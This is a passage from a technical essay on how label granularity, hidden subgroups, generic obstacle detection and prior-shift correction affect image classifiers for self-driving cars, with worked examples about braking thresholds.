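Hong and colleagues prove that, as $d$ grows, the error rate with broad labels tends to zero on easy test images but stays above a fixed level on hard ones for as long as training can realistically run. They also prove that with narrow labels the error rate tends to zero on both. The number of subclasses must be large enough for the common feature to dominate (at least a power of $\log d$), but for the result on narrow labels it must not exceed $d^{0.4}$.

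The proofs make the strong assumptions that the labels contain no errors and that the features are completely uncorrelated and equally strong. They cover a two-layer network whose output weights stay fixed. They also assume that all the training images are easy, which the researchers admit exaggerates the effect. A real collection contains some half-hidden pedestrians, and a network trained on "person" would learn something from them. The theorems also score each broad class by its highest narrow-class score instead of adding the narrow scores together. They describe a plausible mechanism, but a developer can't use them to predict how large the benefit will be on a given set of images.

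Hong and colleagues ran experiments with pretraining, in which a network first learns one set of labels and then continues training on the labels it will be used for. They pretrained a vision transformer, a newer design than the convolutional network, on a very large image collection and finished its training on a smaller one. Accuracy rose with the number of classes used in pretraining. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2023), reports that with only about 1,000 pretraining classes, the transformer was hardly more accurate than one trained on the smaller collection alone, even though it was trained on about ten times as many images.

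They also used photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, where the broad task was to identify which of 11 groups a species belonged to. Errors fell as the pretraining labels became finer, up to about 1,000 classes, and then rose. If every image has its own label, a network can only learn irrelevant details. Randomly assigned labels gave the worst results. Labels from a clustering program worked better when it clustered images within each of the 11 groups than when it ignored the groups. The subclasses therefore have to reflect real visual differences and fit inside the broad classes, so splitting "person" by image number or recording date would not help.

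### When broad labels win

Pirovano and colleagues looked for the point at which narrow labels stop helping. They used four image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), cursive Japanese characters (K-MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They took eight classes from each dataset and grouped them into two broad classes of four. In CIFAR-10, for example, one broad class contained aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks, and the other contained dogs, deer, birds and cats. They trained one network on the two broad labels and another on the eight narrow labels, then added the second network's probabilities within each broad class to get its broad prediction. They trained each version 30 times from different random starting weights.

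On all four datasets, narrow labels gave better accuracy than broad ones when there were few training images, but lost their advantage when there were many. With the number of images held fixed, networks with more neurons did better with narrow labels, and those with fewer did better with broad labels. Pirovano and colleagues combine these findings in one ratio, the number of adjustable parameters divided by the number of training images. Narrow labels tend to do better when this ratio is high. The ratio at which they start to do better differs between datasets, so a developer has to find it by experiment.

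The training loss helps to explain the pattern. For an image whose true narrow class $c$ lies in the broad class $B$, with $P_B$ the sum of the probabilities in $B$,

$$-\log p_c = -\log P_B - \log \frac{p_c}{P_B}.$$

The first term on the right is the loss for the broad question, and the second is an extra penalty for failing to separate the subclasses. If the object in the earlier example is a child, the total is $-\log 0.30 = 1.204$, of which 0.598 comes from uncertainty about whether it is a person and 0.606 from uncertainty about which kind of person. When images are scarce, many settings of the network fit the broad labels equally well, and the extra penalty favours those that also separate the subclasses, which tend to do better on new images. When images are plentiful, the broad labels already narrow down the choice, and a small network uses part of its limited capacity to tell children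 from adults. Consistent with this, the networks with narrow labels became less accurate on their own training images at about the point where they began to do worse than those with broad labels.

Pirovano and colleagues suggest multiplying the extra penalty by a factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1, so that developers can choose a compromise between broad and narrow training. They have not tested this idea.

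Whether narrow labels help also depends on how the classes are grouped. To separate cats and dogs from cars and trucks, a network needs only a boundary between animals and vehicles, so the boundary between cats and dogs is of no use. Pirovano and colleagues call this high boundary redundancy. If the broad classes are instead "cat or truck" and "dog or car", the network has to tell cats from dogs to answer the broad question. Little of what it learns from the narrow labels is then wasted, and redundancy is low. In their tests, narrow labels never beat broad ones on the animal-or-vehicle task but consistently beat them on the mixed one.

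They then built an artificial dataset in which they could set the redundancy exactly. Its points lie on concentric circles that alternate between two broad classes. If each circle is its own subclass, the narrow and broad boundaries coincide and redundancy is zero. Mixing points from several subclasses on each circle raises redundancy. Networks trained on narrow labels did worse as redundancy rose, and with zero redundancy they never did worse than the network trained on broad labels.

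The researchers found no general way to measure redundancy in real images. As a rough substitute, they train a simple linear classifier to tell the broad classes apart and use its score. Across different groupings of the clothing images, a higher score went with a smaller gain from narrow labels (correlation −0.62). Chen and colleagues had seen a similar tendency when they shuffled the ten CIFAR-10 classes between two broad ones. Narrow labels gained 0.78 points when the broad classes were animals and vehicles, and up to 2.78 points when the groupings mixed the two.

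For a car, this suggests that splitting "person" into "child" and "adult" will do little to help it tell people from posts, since that task doesn't depend on the boundary between child and adult. The legal categories of Mori and colleagues are better candidates for splitting. A network may well learn a mixed category, such as one that holds both trees and walls, more easily as two visually distinct classes whose probabilities it can add. Nobody in these studies tried this on road images.

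Pirovano and colleagues mostly used small networks, with a single hidden layer and as few as 10 neurons. They also tested convolutional networks, where narrow labels again helped more with low redundancy. But for AlexNet, a larger network from 2012, they found a transition in the opposite direction at very high ratios of parameters to images, and they can't yet explain it. Chen and colleagues' 18-layer network had gained from narrow labels on nearly the same animal-or-vehicle task, so the architecture probably matters too. Pirovano and colleagues leave transformers for later work, and Hong and colleagues' transformer result doesn't settle the question for them, because it concerns pretraining on one collection for use on another. A developer with a large modern network would have to train it with broad labels and with narrow ones and compare the results, preferably using a score that counts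 a missed person as worse than a needless stop, since all of these experiments count every error equally.

### Weak groups inside a broad class

Even if narrow labels don't improve accuracy, they may reveal where a classifier fails. For example, *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays with 14 labels. One label was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest. Doctors treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain.

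He then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that an image with the condition gets a higher score than an image without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. About 80 per cent of the cases had drains, so the overall figure mostly reflected the easier group. Patients with drains had already been treated, and an untreated pneumothorax can kill. The network was therefore weakest on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, probably because it had partly learned to recognise the drain.

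(The three figures don't quite fit together. If all of them used the same images without pneumothorax, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the other two, about 0.91. The contrast between the groups is large enough to survive this.)

A network for hip fractures had a similar problem on a smaller scale. It found 98.1 per cent of 643 fractures, but only 91.1 per cent of the 81 that ran through the neck of the thigh bone. About 7 of the roughly 12 fractures it missed were therefore in a group that made up 13 per cent of the cases.

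Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such groups. Experts can list and label the subclasses in advance, but they will find only the ones they think of. They can also look through the errors for patterns, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a rare one. Or a program can cluster the images by the network's internal features and compare error rates between clusters. On the chest X-rays, 17 per cent of the pneumothorax cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84 per cent in the low-error cluster, so clustering would have revealed the problem. On X-rays of bones and joints, clustering separated the known subclasses poorly.

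All three methods need extra labels only for the test images. A developer can train on "person" and have annotators mark wheelchair users and people pushing bicycles only in the test set, which is much smaller than the training set. The need to find weak subclasses is therefore a stronger reason to use narrow labels in testing than in training. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* recommends evaluating each relevant subset separately, and notes that this is possible only if the test set contains the information needed to identify the subsets.

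That information is often missing or describes the wrong things. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compared groups defined by recorded attributes, such as age and sex, with groups found by a clustering program. The task was to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. The program found groups with under 60 per cent accuracy, while most groups were near 90 per cent. No group defined by any of the 20 recorded attributes had accuracy that low.

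On skin lesions, the program found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions that the classifier labelled with only 5 per cent accuracy. That is about 37 correct answers, so the classifier must have called at least 684 benign lesions malignant, and nearly all its errors were false alarms. The program used the classifier's own predictions to form the groups. In a dataset with very few cancers, a group of images that the classifier calls malignant will nearly always have low accuracy, so the classifier may have no other weakness specific to this group.

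Some groups of images that a classifier handles poorly would be hard to name. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) grouped chest X-rays by how much fine and coarse detail they contained, without looking at diagnoses or patient records. Performance varied more between these groups than between random groups with the same sizes and mix of labels, sometimes nearly twice as much. Classifiers often did much worse on images with an unusual mix of detail, though in a few datasets they did better. The differences may come from scanners or image processing, and no annotator would think to make a class for them. A dirty lens or a new image sensor could plausibly create such a group among images from a car's camera.

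A classifier can remain weak on a group even after that group has been identified and used in training. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated missing information such as age and image quality from the images themselves, and corrected the estimates using a small set of images whose true values were known. They used the resulting groups in five existing training methods on three medical datasets. The accuracy of the worst group rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and dataset, but accuracy averaged over the classes fell in four of them, once by 8.5 points. For skin lesions, the best combination still had only 49.4 per cent accuracy in its worst group, against an average of 74.5 per cent.

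### Retreating to a broader answer

Designers can also organise the classes in a tree, so that the classifier can output a broader class when a narrow one is too uncertain. For example, it can output "person" if it can't distinguish a child from an adult. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024) formalises this with a confidence threshold, below which the classifier moves to a less specific class. The tree lets the classifier reduce errors by giving up detail gradually, whereas an ordinary classifier with a reject option can only output a label at its usual level of detail or no label.

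When a program retreats to a broader class, its answer depends on how it chooses that class. In the earlier example, suppose "child" and "adult" belong to "person", "post" belongs to "fixed object", and an answer needs a probability of at least 0.5. If the program adds up the probabilities in each branch and picks the most specific class that qualifies, the answer is "person", at 0.55. If it starts from the most probable narrow class and moves up, it goes from "post" to "fixed object", still at 0.40, and ends at "object". It misses "person" because it starts on the less probable branch.

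Another design uses separate broad and narrow classifiers, which can contradict each other. In *A neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification* (2026), the narrow label's parent replaces the broad answer only when the narrow classifier is confident and the broad one is not. Results were stable over a wide range of confidence thresholds, and setting both to 0.5 gave the best balance between accuracy and agreement of the two levels. That setting is sensible for a benchmark but could be dangerous in a car. For example, if the broad classifier gives 0.45 to "person" and 0.40 to "fixed object", and the narrow one gives 0.60 to "post", the rule changes the answer from "person" to "fixed object", even though a person is still quite likely according to the broad classifier.

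Some recent methods guarantee that the error rate on new images from the same source stays below a chosen limit on average. To achieve this, developers use a separate set of labelled images to choose the threshold. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) returns the smallest and most specific set of classes it can while ensuring that the set contains the true class with the required probability. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) applies the same kind of guarantee to a choice between the narrow class, its parent and the root of the tree, and can adapt the choice to the classifier's confidence about each image. Because the limit applies only to the average, a classifier could meet it and still be wrong about every pedestrian pushing a bicycle.

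Vague answers also have drawbacks that an error rate doesn't measure. A classifier that always answers "object" would be right about everything on the road, but it would be useless. Developers need to report how specific the answers are as well as how often they are right.

The planner must also have a safe response to each broad answer. In Tempe, Uber's software made worse predictions when its label changed from "bicycle" to the vaguer "other". Mori and colleagues' tree has a related problem. A planner that applied only the broader category's duties would become less careful as the classifier became less certain. If it instead applied the stricter duties owed to a child, the car would also slow down for an adult the classifier was unsure about.

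## Detecting obstacles without naming them

Some developers avoid the choice between broad and narrow classes by having the car detect which parts of the space ahead are solid and keep out of them. The car then doesn't need to name an object to brake for it.

Tesla has publicly argued for this approach since 2022, when Ashok Elluswamy, who led its driving software, presented its "occupancy networks". According to Gizchina's *Tesla elaborately explains how its Autopilot system works*, these networks let a car avoid an obstacle without recognising it. 42how (2022) lists the problems Tesla wanted to fix, including objects missing from the dataset and the use of one fixed rectangle for every object in a category. NVIDIA, which sells computers and software for cars, describes a similar system that steers around trees or curb stones without training on those specific classes.

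Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Occ3D*, write that detectors with fixed classes typically miss objects outside the label set, which are rare but critical for safety. *Scene as Occupancy* (2023) adds that a box describes even listed objects badly if they have an odd shape, such as a truck with a long gas pipe sticking out behind it. Road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014, according to figures from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, cited by Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*.

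### Measuring solid space

A reflected lidar pulse gives the distance to whatever it hit. Software can divide the space around the car into cells, then mark the cell where the pulse stopped as occupied and the cells it crossed as free. Cells that no pulse reached, such as those behind a parked van, are unobserved, and a car that treated them as free could drive into somebody stepping out.

Single readings can be wrong, so the software combines them. If $P$ is the current probability that a cell is occupied, and $q$ is the probability that the new reading would give on its own (starting from even odds), the update is

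$$\frac{P}{1-P} \;\leftarrow\; \frac{P}{1-P} \times \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Three reflections with $q = 0.7$ raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.93, and one pulse that passes through with $q = 0.3$ lowers it to 0.84. This classical method assumes that nothing moves, so a person walking across the road leaves a trail of cells that still look partly occupied.

Radar measures distance directly and works better in darkness and bad weather. Its readings are harder to turn into a map of free space, and NVIDIA trains a neural network to do it. A pair of cameras can measure an object's distance $Z$ from its shift $d$ between the two images, using $Z = fB/d$, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ is the gap between the cameras. With $f = 2{,}000$ and $B = 0.3$ metres, an object 50 metres away shifts by 12 pixels, and an error of one pixel changes the estimated distance by about 4 metres.

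Lidar and stereo cameras measure surfaces without a label set, but they measure the road as well, so the software has to remove the ground before it can treat what remains as an obstacle. Nekrasov and colleagues note that methods for doing this are sensitive to their settings and miss many smaller objects. In their recordings, a typical object on the road was under a metre high and returned fewer than 50 lidar points on average, in scans of around 100,000 points.

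### Predicting which cells are occupied

An occupancy network estimates the state of each cell in a grid around the car from camera images, without lidar on the car. In the version of nuScenes that Tian and colleagues prepared, the grid reaches 40 metres from the car in each direction and has 640,000 cells, each 0.4 metres across. Annotators can't label such a grid from photographs, so the researchers built the labels from lidar recordings.

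The researchers pool the lidar points from all the frames of a recording. Points from buildings and road go into one common map. For a moving car or pedestrian, they cut out the points inside the box that annotators drew around it, combine them across frames, and put the completed shape back where the object was at each moment. They then fill holes in the surfaces and trace rays from the sensors to mark every cell of a 3D grid as occupied, free or unobserved. Finally, they compare the result with labelled images and delete cells that stick out beyond an object's outline. Occupied cells get a class name, or "general object" if the label set has none.

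The label set still affects the shapes a network learns. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that some moving things, such as running animals, may have no bounding box. The points from a running deer would then go into the map of stationary objects as a smear along its path, and a network trained on that map would learn the wrong shape for a deer.

They score networks by intersection over union (IoU). For each class, this is the number of cells labelled with that class in both the network's output and the correct answer, divided by the number labelled with it in either. If an object fills ten cells and the network marks ten, five of them correctly, the IoU is 5/15, or 33 per cent. The table compares their network with *ODG* (2025), a later network that represents moving and stationary things separately.

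| Cells | Tian and colleagues, 2023 (IoU, %) | *ODG*, 2025 (IoU, %) |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, cars | 42.24 | 52.09 |
| nuScenes, "others" | 8.09 | 14.11 |
| Waymo, vehicles | 28.09 | 31.34 |
| Waymo, pedestrians | 8.22 | 19.06 |
| Waymo, general objects | 6.26 | 5.09 |

On the Waymo recordings, the newer network is better on vehicles and pedestrians and slightly worse on unnamed objects. The method is meant to find unnamed objects, but the score requires the right label as well as the right place. If the network marks a rubbish bin's cells as occupied but labels them "vegetation", it gets no credit, although a car would still avoid the bin. Small objects also lose most of their score if the prediction is one cell off. A fairer test would check only whether the cells of unnamed objects were marked as occupied, but neither paper reports that separately.

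The grid's range also limits how much time a car has to stop. At 44 mph, the speed of the Uber car in Tempe, a car covers 40 metres in about two seconds. Stopping within that distance takes firm braking, at nearly 5 m/s², even if the network detects the obstacle as soon as it enters the grid.

Some newer networks need fewer labels. *LegoOcc++* (2026), in its test on driving scenes, learns shapes by rendering its predicted scene across neighbouring video frames, and takes names from a separate program that matches images to text. This training does not need a box around the deer, but networks trained this way have so far been less accurate. In the comparison in *ODG*, the better of two networks trained without manual labels has a mean IoU of 16.02 per cent, against 38.18 for *ODG*, and neither of those two networks has a score for "others". *OccAny* (2026) criticises existing methods for relying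 on annotations from the same kind of scene and on exact knowledge of where the sensors sit, which makes them hard to use on another car or in another city.

### Training a detector on "any object"

Designers can also take an ordinary labelled dataset, merge all its classes into "object", and train a detector to separate objects from background. But everything without a box then counts as background. If annotators drew boxes around cars and people but not rubbish bins, every bin in the training images is an example of something to ignore.

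Test sets also leave many unknown objects unmarked. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026), which proposes a detector of this kind, comes with a relabelled test set that marks more than four times as many unknown objects as the original. A detector tested on the original set would have got no credit for finding the unmarked ones.

Early road-anomaly benchmarks avoided this by controlling which objects appeared. Lost and Found (2016) used small items placed on real streets, Fishyscapes pasted objects into street photographs, and SegmentMeIfYouCan combined staged obstacles with unusual scenes from the web. Some methods also train on pasted objects. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses cut-outs from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. The detector then learns what counts as an unknown object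 from the classes in COCO's label set.

*Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a method that trains on artificial shapes belonging to no class. The training program picks a random patch of road in a lidar scan and generates smooth random noise over it. It raises the points where the noise is highest, by an amount that depends on the noise, and labels the largest connected lump "unknown". With these lumps, the method reached an average precision (the share of flagged points that are correct, averaged over all thresholds) of 67 per cent on the validation set of STU, the lidar dataset that Nekrasov and colleagues recorded. It reached 2 per cent when it trained only on objects left out of the label set, such as bins, parking meters and lamps. The paper attributes such failures to the small number of repetitive shapes among the left-out objects.

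Most scenes in STU are staged, with chairs, buckets and surfboards placed on quiet roads. The methods below all use the same underlying network and are scored on STU's hidden test set. The last column is calculated from the recall and combined scores in the papers.

| Method | Average precision by point (%) | Objects found (%) | Predicted objects that were real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class score | 0.95 | 26.14 | 1 |
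| Agreement among three networks | 5.17 | 16.75 | 8 |
| Extra class for leftovers | 3.92 | 17.64 | 5 |
| Artificial lumps, full method | 61.31 | 25.58 | 40 |

The full method finds no more objects than checking only the classifier's highest score, but far fewer of its alarms are false. The recall figures probably understate how often a car could detect an obstacle, because an object counts as found only if the prediction overlaps it by more than half, and a car could brake on less. Even so, three in ten would be a poor rate for chairs in the road, and these scores give no evidence that the true rate is close to 100 per cent.

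The older methods misclassify objects, as the system in Tempe did. Nekrasov and colleagues show an example in which the network labels a chair on the road "other-vehicle" with high confidence, and they report that large objects outside the class list are often labelled as pedestrians or vehicles.

*DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test because some of its 52 driving scenes were recorded at night or in rain or snow. The scenes have ladders, shopping carts and cardboard boxes on or beside the road. The best method, LIDO, had an AUC of 0.917, but at the threshold that caught 95 per cent of the points on unknown objects, it also flagged 33 per cent of the points on ordinary road, buildings and cars. In a joint test, where the network had to name listed objects and flag unlisted ones, the IoU for unlisted objects was 1.07 per cent, which means there were about 92 false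 alarms or misses for every point it flagged correctly. Mean IoU on the listed classes fell from 41 per cent to 23 per cent because false alarms replaced correct names.

Yan and colleagues did not test the method with artificial lumps, so it may do better with them. They also used one scan at a time. A system that tracks objects over time should improve on these figures, because it can easily discard a false alarm that disappears in the next scan, and a real ladder gets easier to detect as the car approaches.

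### Matching image regions to text

Open-vocabulary detectors learn from images paired with text, many of them from the web. In the basic design, one network turns an image region into a list of numbers $v$ and another turns a phrase into a list $t$ of the same length. Training makes the two lists similar when the phrase describes the region, as measured by

$$s = \frac{v \cdot t}{\lVert v \rVert\,\lVert t \rVert}.$$

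To look for something new, an engineer types a phrase, and the detector returns the regions that score highest. Nobody has to retrain it.

Open-vocabulary detectors can find many obstacles that older detectors miss. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) tested several open-vocabulary detectors on 179 images from Lost and Found, each with one marked object. Grounding DINO, given the word "object", missed 25 of the marked objects, while a conventional detector missed 142. Grounding DINO also returned about ten other boxes per image, some of which may have been real things that nobody had marked.

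The wording mattered a great deal. With "obstacle on the street", Grounding DINO missed 61 objects, and the area under its precision-recall curve fell from 0.65 to 0.07. YOLO-World, another such detector, missed 46 objects with "object on the street" and 170 with "obstacle on the street". An engineer who had not tested the alternatives might well have chosen "obstacle".

The list of phrases has thus become the label set. One phrase in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) is "a buckboard wagon traveling on a public road alongside vehicles", which someone could write only if they already knew about the wagon. *Identifying the Unknown* (2026) warns that detectors needing such a list often give false positives on novel objects. It favours models without prompts, including one that chooses among about 43,000 nouns, which still form a label set,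 though one with few obvious gaps.

Adding a noun to an open-vocabulary model's list of classes doesn't guarantee that the model can recognise the object. *Identifying the Unknown* points out that these models miss things that are scarce in their training data, so the training distribution matters as much as it does for an ordinary classifier. The training data is also harder to inspect. A carmaker can count the wheelchair users in its own recordings, but it often has no access to the web images used to train a model it downloads, or no record of what they contain.

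Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAD*, labelled 90 rare categories, some with fewer than 50 examples, in 423,000 driving images and used models to search for them by text. Extra training on these categories helped considerably, but they still call the results unsatisfactory. Mütze and colleagues found that an object's position could matter more than what it was. They used an image generator to add thousands of strange objects to the same street scenes, and the detectors kept missing objects in the same few scenes whatever the objects were, a problem that a longer list of text phrases would not fix.

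### What a car needs names for

The main objection to relying on obstacle detection alone is that much of a driver's duty depends on what things are. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, even when they are approaching from the opposite direction on an undivided road. An occupancy grid would show a large solid object in the opposite lane and a clear path ahead. A police officer standing beside a junction with one hand raised is also outside the car's path. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about construction workers, whom a car must recognise although they seldom appear in driving data. It adds features from an open-vocabulary model to a lidar detector with named classes, and reports large gains on rare classes.

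A plastic bag drifting across a motorway poses the opposite problem, because it may produce lidar points and fill a cell, but braking hard for it can cause a crash. The benchmarks don't help much with this. Yan and colleagues put foam blocks, garbage bags and metal barriers under the single label "outlier", so a perfect score on their test would not show that a detector could tell which of these a car can safely hit.

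Knowing what an object is also helps to predict its movement, though its measured speed can provide much of the same information. In the Tempe crash, an obstacle map of present positions would have shown a need to brake only about 1.5 seconds before impact, at roughly 6.5 m/s² with no delay. A map that also recorded the speed and direction of each occupied cell could have shown that need seconds earlier.

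### Running an obstacle channel beside a classifier

Defenders of generic detection can reply that a car can use it alongside a classifier. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes open-source driving software whose lidar pipeline includes obstacle segmentation, an occupancy grid and object recognition. The car can use the classifier to determine how it must behave towards each kind of object, and obstacle detection to avoid collisions.

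To combine the classifier with the grid, the software can match each classified box to the occupied cells inside it and give those cells the name. Any occupied cells left over become an unnamed obstacle, which the car avoids using the obstacle's measured position and speed. A name alone should be able to make the car more careful, because a school bus in the next lane calls for caution even though it is not in the way. Letting a name cancel braking is riskier. Under the invented penalties used earlier for the bag and the person, the car may drive on only if the probability of a person is below 0.1 per cent, and a classifier's confidence is weak evidence of that when the object belongs to none of its classes.

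Lidar can also reveal a false detection by the camera. In an example from Waymo (2021), the camera detects a stop sign where the lidar shows only a shop window or the back of a bus, so the "sign" must be a reflection or an advertisement.

Suppose the classifier misses 5 per cent of the people in the lane and the obstacle channel misses 10 per cent. If the car brakes when either detects someone, and their errors are independent, the car misses 0.5 per cent. If the obstacle channel also misses everyone the classifier misses, the car still misses 5 per cent. Autoware's channels share their lidar preprocessing, so a point lost at that stage is lost to both. Placing one channel after the other is worse. In *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025), any cell the network predicts to be empty gets the lowest possible anomaly score, so the anomaly detector cannot recover an object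 that the occupancy network missed.

A car that brakes on either signal also brakes on false alarms from both. A lidar that scans ten times a second makes 36,000 scans an hour, and if one in 10,000 shows a phantom obstacle in the lane, the car brakes unnecessarily three or four times an hour. Requiring three scans in a row removes most random errors but delays braking by 0.2 seconds, or about 4 metres at the speed of the Tempe car. This requirement doesn't filter out steam from a manhole, which can show up in every scan.

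Passengers would not tolerate this for long, and a following driver might not stop in time. Developers who fear false alarms may also weaken the system, as Uber did when it delayed braking for a second. In a post quoted by Teslarati (2022), Elluswamy said that Autopilot prevented about 40 crashes a day in which drivers had pressed the accelerator by mistake, and that occupancy predictions were already helping to prevent collisions. The crash figure is the company's own, and the post does not include a count of needless interventions.

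The acceptable amount of false braking depends on what is behind the car. With the same invented penalties, the car should brake for an alarm even when 99 in 100 alarms are false. If a lorry is close behind, needless braking might be 50 times as harmful, and the car should brake hard only if the chance of a person exceeds 5 per cent. The car can often avoid this choice by slowing gently at the first uncertain alarm. Gentle braking from the first radar detection would have been enough in Tempe, and few drivers would run into a car that slowed that gradually.

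## Training on typical traffic or on rare hazards

These braking thresholds are only useful if the classifier's probabilities are right, and those probabilities depend partly on how often each kind of object appeared in training. A network trained on images where one in ten shows a person lying in the road will report such people far more readily than one trained on ordinary traffic, where they hardly ever appear. Developers therefore have to decide how common each hazard should be in the training images and account for that choice in how the car uses the classifier's output.

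### How to choose the images

Some engineers would choose training images that match what the car will meet, for example by keeping random frames from ordinary driving. Standard machine-learning theory assumes that training images come from the same source as the images the classifier will see in use. If they do, its measured error rates apply to the road without adjustment. The drawback is that random frames include few examples of rare hazards. If 1 frame in 10,000 shows a person lying in the road, a million random frames contain about 100 such frames, and a network could classify 99.99 per cent of the million correctly while missing every person lying in the road.

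Others would overweight rare and dangerous cases. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at the car-parts supplier Bosch point out that the usual training loss gives every image the same weight, whereas safety engineers usually define risk as exposure (how often something happens) times severity. They describe adding severity either by giving dangerous images larger weights in the loss or by showing them more often, which creates an "adjusted exposure". Either way, somebody has to decide which cases are dangerous, and any case they forget counts for less in training than its frequency in traffic would give it.

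Developers who distrust such lists would gather the largest and most varied collection they can. Abrecht and colleagues recommend recording in many real situations, because no written description of the operating conditions can specify every texture and every kind of light, and real recordings include details nobody thought to ask for. But more footage alone doesn't make rare hazards a larger share of the data. Ten times as much ordinary driving contains ten times as many people lying in the road, and they still appear in only 1 frame in 10,000.

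A developer can combine these approaches by recording a wide range of traffic and then giving the dangerous cases extra weight in training. To do this safely, the developer has to know how the mix of training images changes the classifier's output.

### From the training mix to the brakes

Let $\pi^T_k$ be the share of class $k$ in the training data and $\pi^O_k$ its share in operation. If a network has accurately learned the class probabilities in its training data, then by Bayes' rule its output $p_T(k \mid x)$ is proportional to $p(x \mid k)\,\pi^T_k$.

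Dividing by $\pi^T_k$ leaves $p(x \mid k)$, apart from a factor that is the same for every class. Multiplying by $\pi^O_k$ and rescaling so that the results add up to 1 then gives the probability in operation:

$$p_O(k \mid x) = \frac{p_T(k \mid x)\,\pi^O_k/\pi^T_k}{\sum_j p_T(j \mid x)\,\pi^O_j/\pi^T_j}.$$

Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, set out this correction for image classifiers. It needs no retraining.

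Suppose a person is lying in the road in 1 in 10 training images but only 1 in 10,000 images in operation, and the classifier outputs 0.5 for "person lying in the road". The corrected weight for a person is $0.5 \times 0.0001/0.1 = 0.0005$, and for no person it is $0.5 \times 0.9999/0.9 = 0.5555$. Dividing the first weight by the sum of the two gives the corrected probability, $0.0005/0.556$, or about 0.0009.

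This looks negligible, but braking is still right if missing a person costs 10,000 times as much as a false stop. Driving on then has an expected cost of about 9, against 1 for braking. By the expected-cost rule, the car should brake whenever the corrected probability is above about 1 in 10,000, which corresponds to an uncorrected output of 0.1. A designer who leaves out one or both of the adjustments gets a very different car:

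| The designer allows for | The car brakes when the raw output exceeds | Real chance of a person at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency and cost | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Frequency only | 0.9991 | 1 in 2 |
| Cost only | 0.0001 | 1 in 11 million |

Correcting only for how often people appear in real traffic gives the most accurate labels, but it is the most dangerous mistake because the car drives on unless the network is almost certain that it sees a person. Correcting only for the harm of missing a person counts that harm twice, because the training mix has already made the network more likely to report one. The car will then keep stopping when no one is there.

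With neither adjustment, the car behaves as if a miss were about 1,100 times as bad as a false stop, a ratio nobody chose. It drives on whenever the output is between 0.1 and 0.5. If half the training images had shown a person lying in the road, a threshold of 0.5 would have been right, because the overweighting would have matched how much worse a miss is than a false stop. Adjusted exposure is meant to produce this match, but it can do so for only one ratio. When a lorry is close behind, a false stop is worse than usual. A designer who has built the ratio into the training images can't change it without retraining, while a planner that uses corrected probabilities needs only a different threshold.

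### What the correction assumes

The formula uses the same $p(x \mid k)$ for training and operation, so it assumes that each class looks the same in both. Sipka and colleagues give the example of an outbreak, in which a disease becomes more common but its symptoms don't change. If the training images show volunteers lying on a dry test track at noon, but the real cases are mostly at night, in dark clothes and partly hidden by a kerb, the assumption fails and adjusting the ratio of priors can't correct the error.

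The outputs must also be calibrated, meaning that when the network gives images 0.9 for a class, 90 per cent of them belong to it. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) notes that modern neural networks are usually not calibrated, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still describes their outputs as often overconfident. In the example, an output of 0.99 corrects to 0.08 and one of 0.9 to 0.008, so if the network gives 0.99 where 0.9 would be justified, the car overestimates the danger tenfold.

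A common repair, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by a constant $T$ that engineers fit on separate labelled images. It can leave the network biased towards particular classes, so the 2019 method also adds a constant $b_k$ to the score of each class:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T + b_j}}.$$

Finally, the designer needs the operating prior, and can estimate it from the classifier's outputs on unlabelled images. If the classifier flags a share $t$ of real cases and a share $f$ of everything else, and flags a share $q$ of all images in operation, the true share is $(q-f)/(t-f)$. This works for common classes but is unreliable for very rare ones. Suppose $t$ is 95 per cent, $f$ is 1 per cent and the true share is 1 in 10,000. If the developer's tests put $f$ at 0.9 per cent, the estimate is nearly 12 times the true share, and if they put it at 1.1 per cent, the estimate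 is negative. Sipka and colleagues developed a method that rules out negative estimates, but it can't make up for an imprecise value of $f$. For a hazard this rare, accident records or road surveys are probably a better source.

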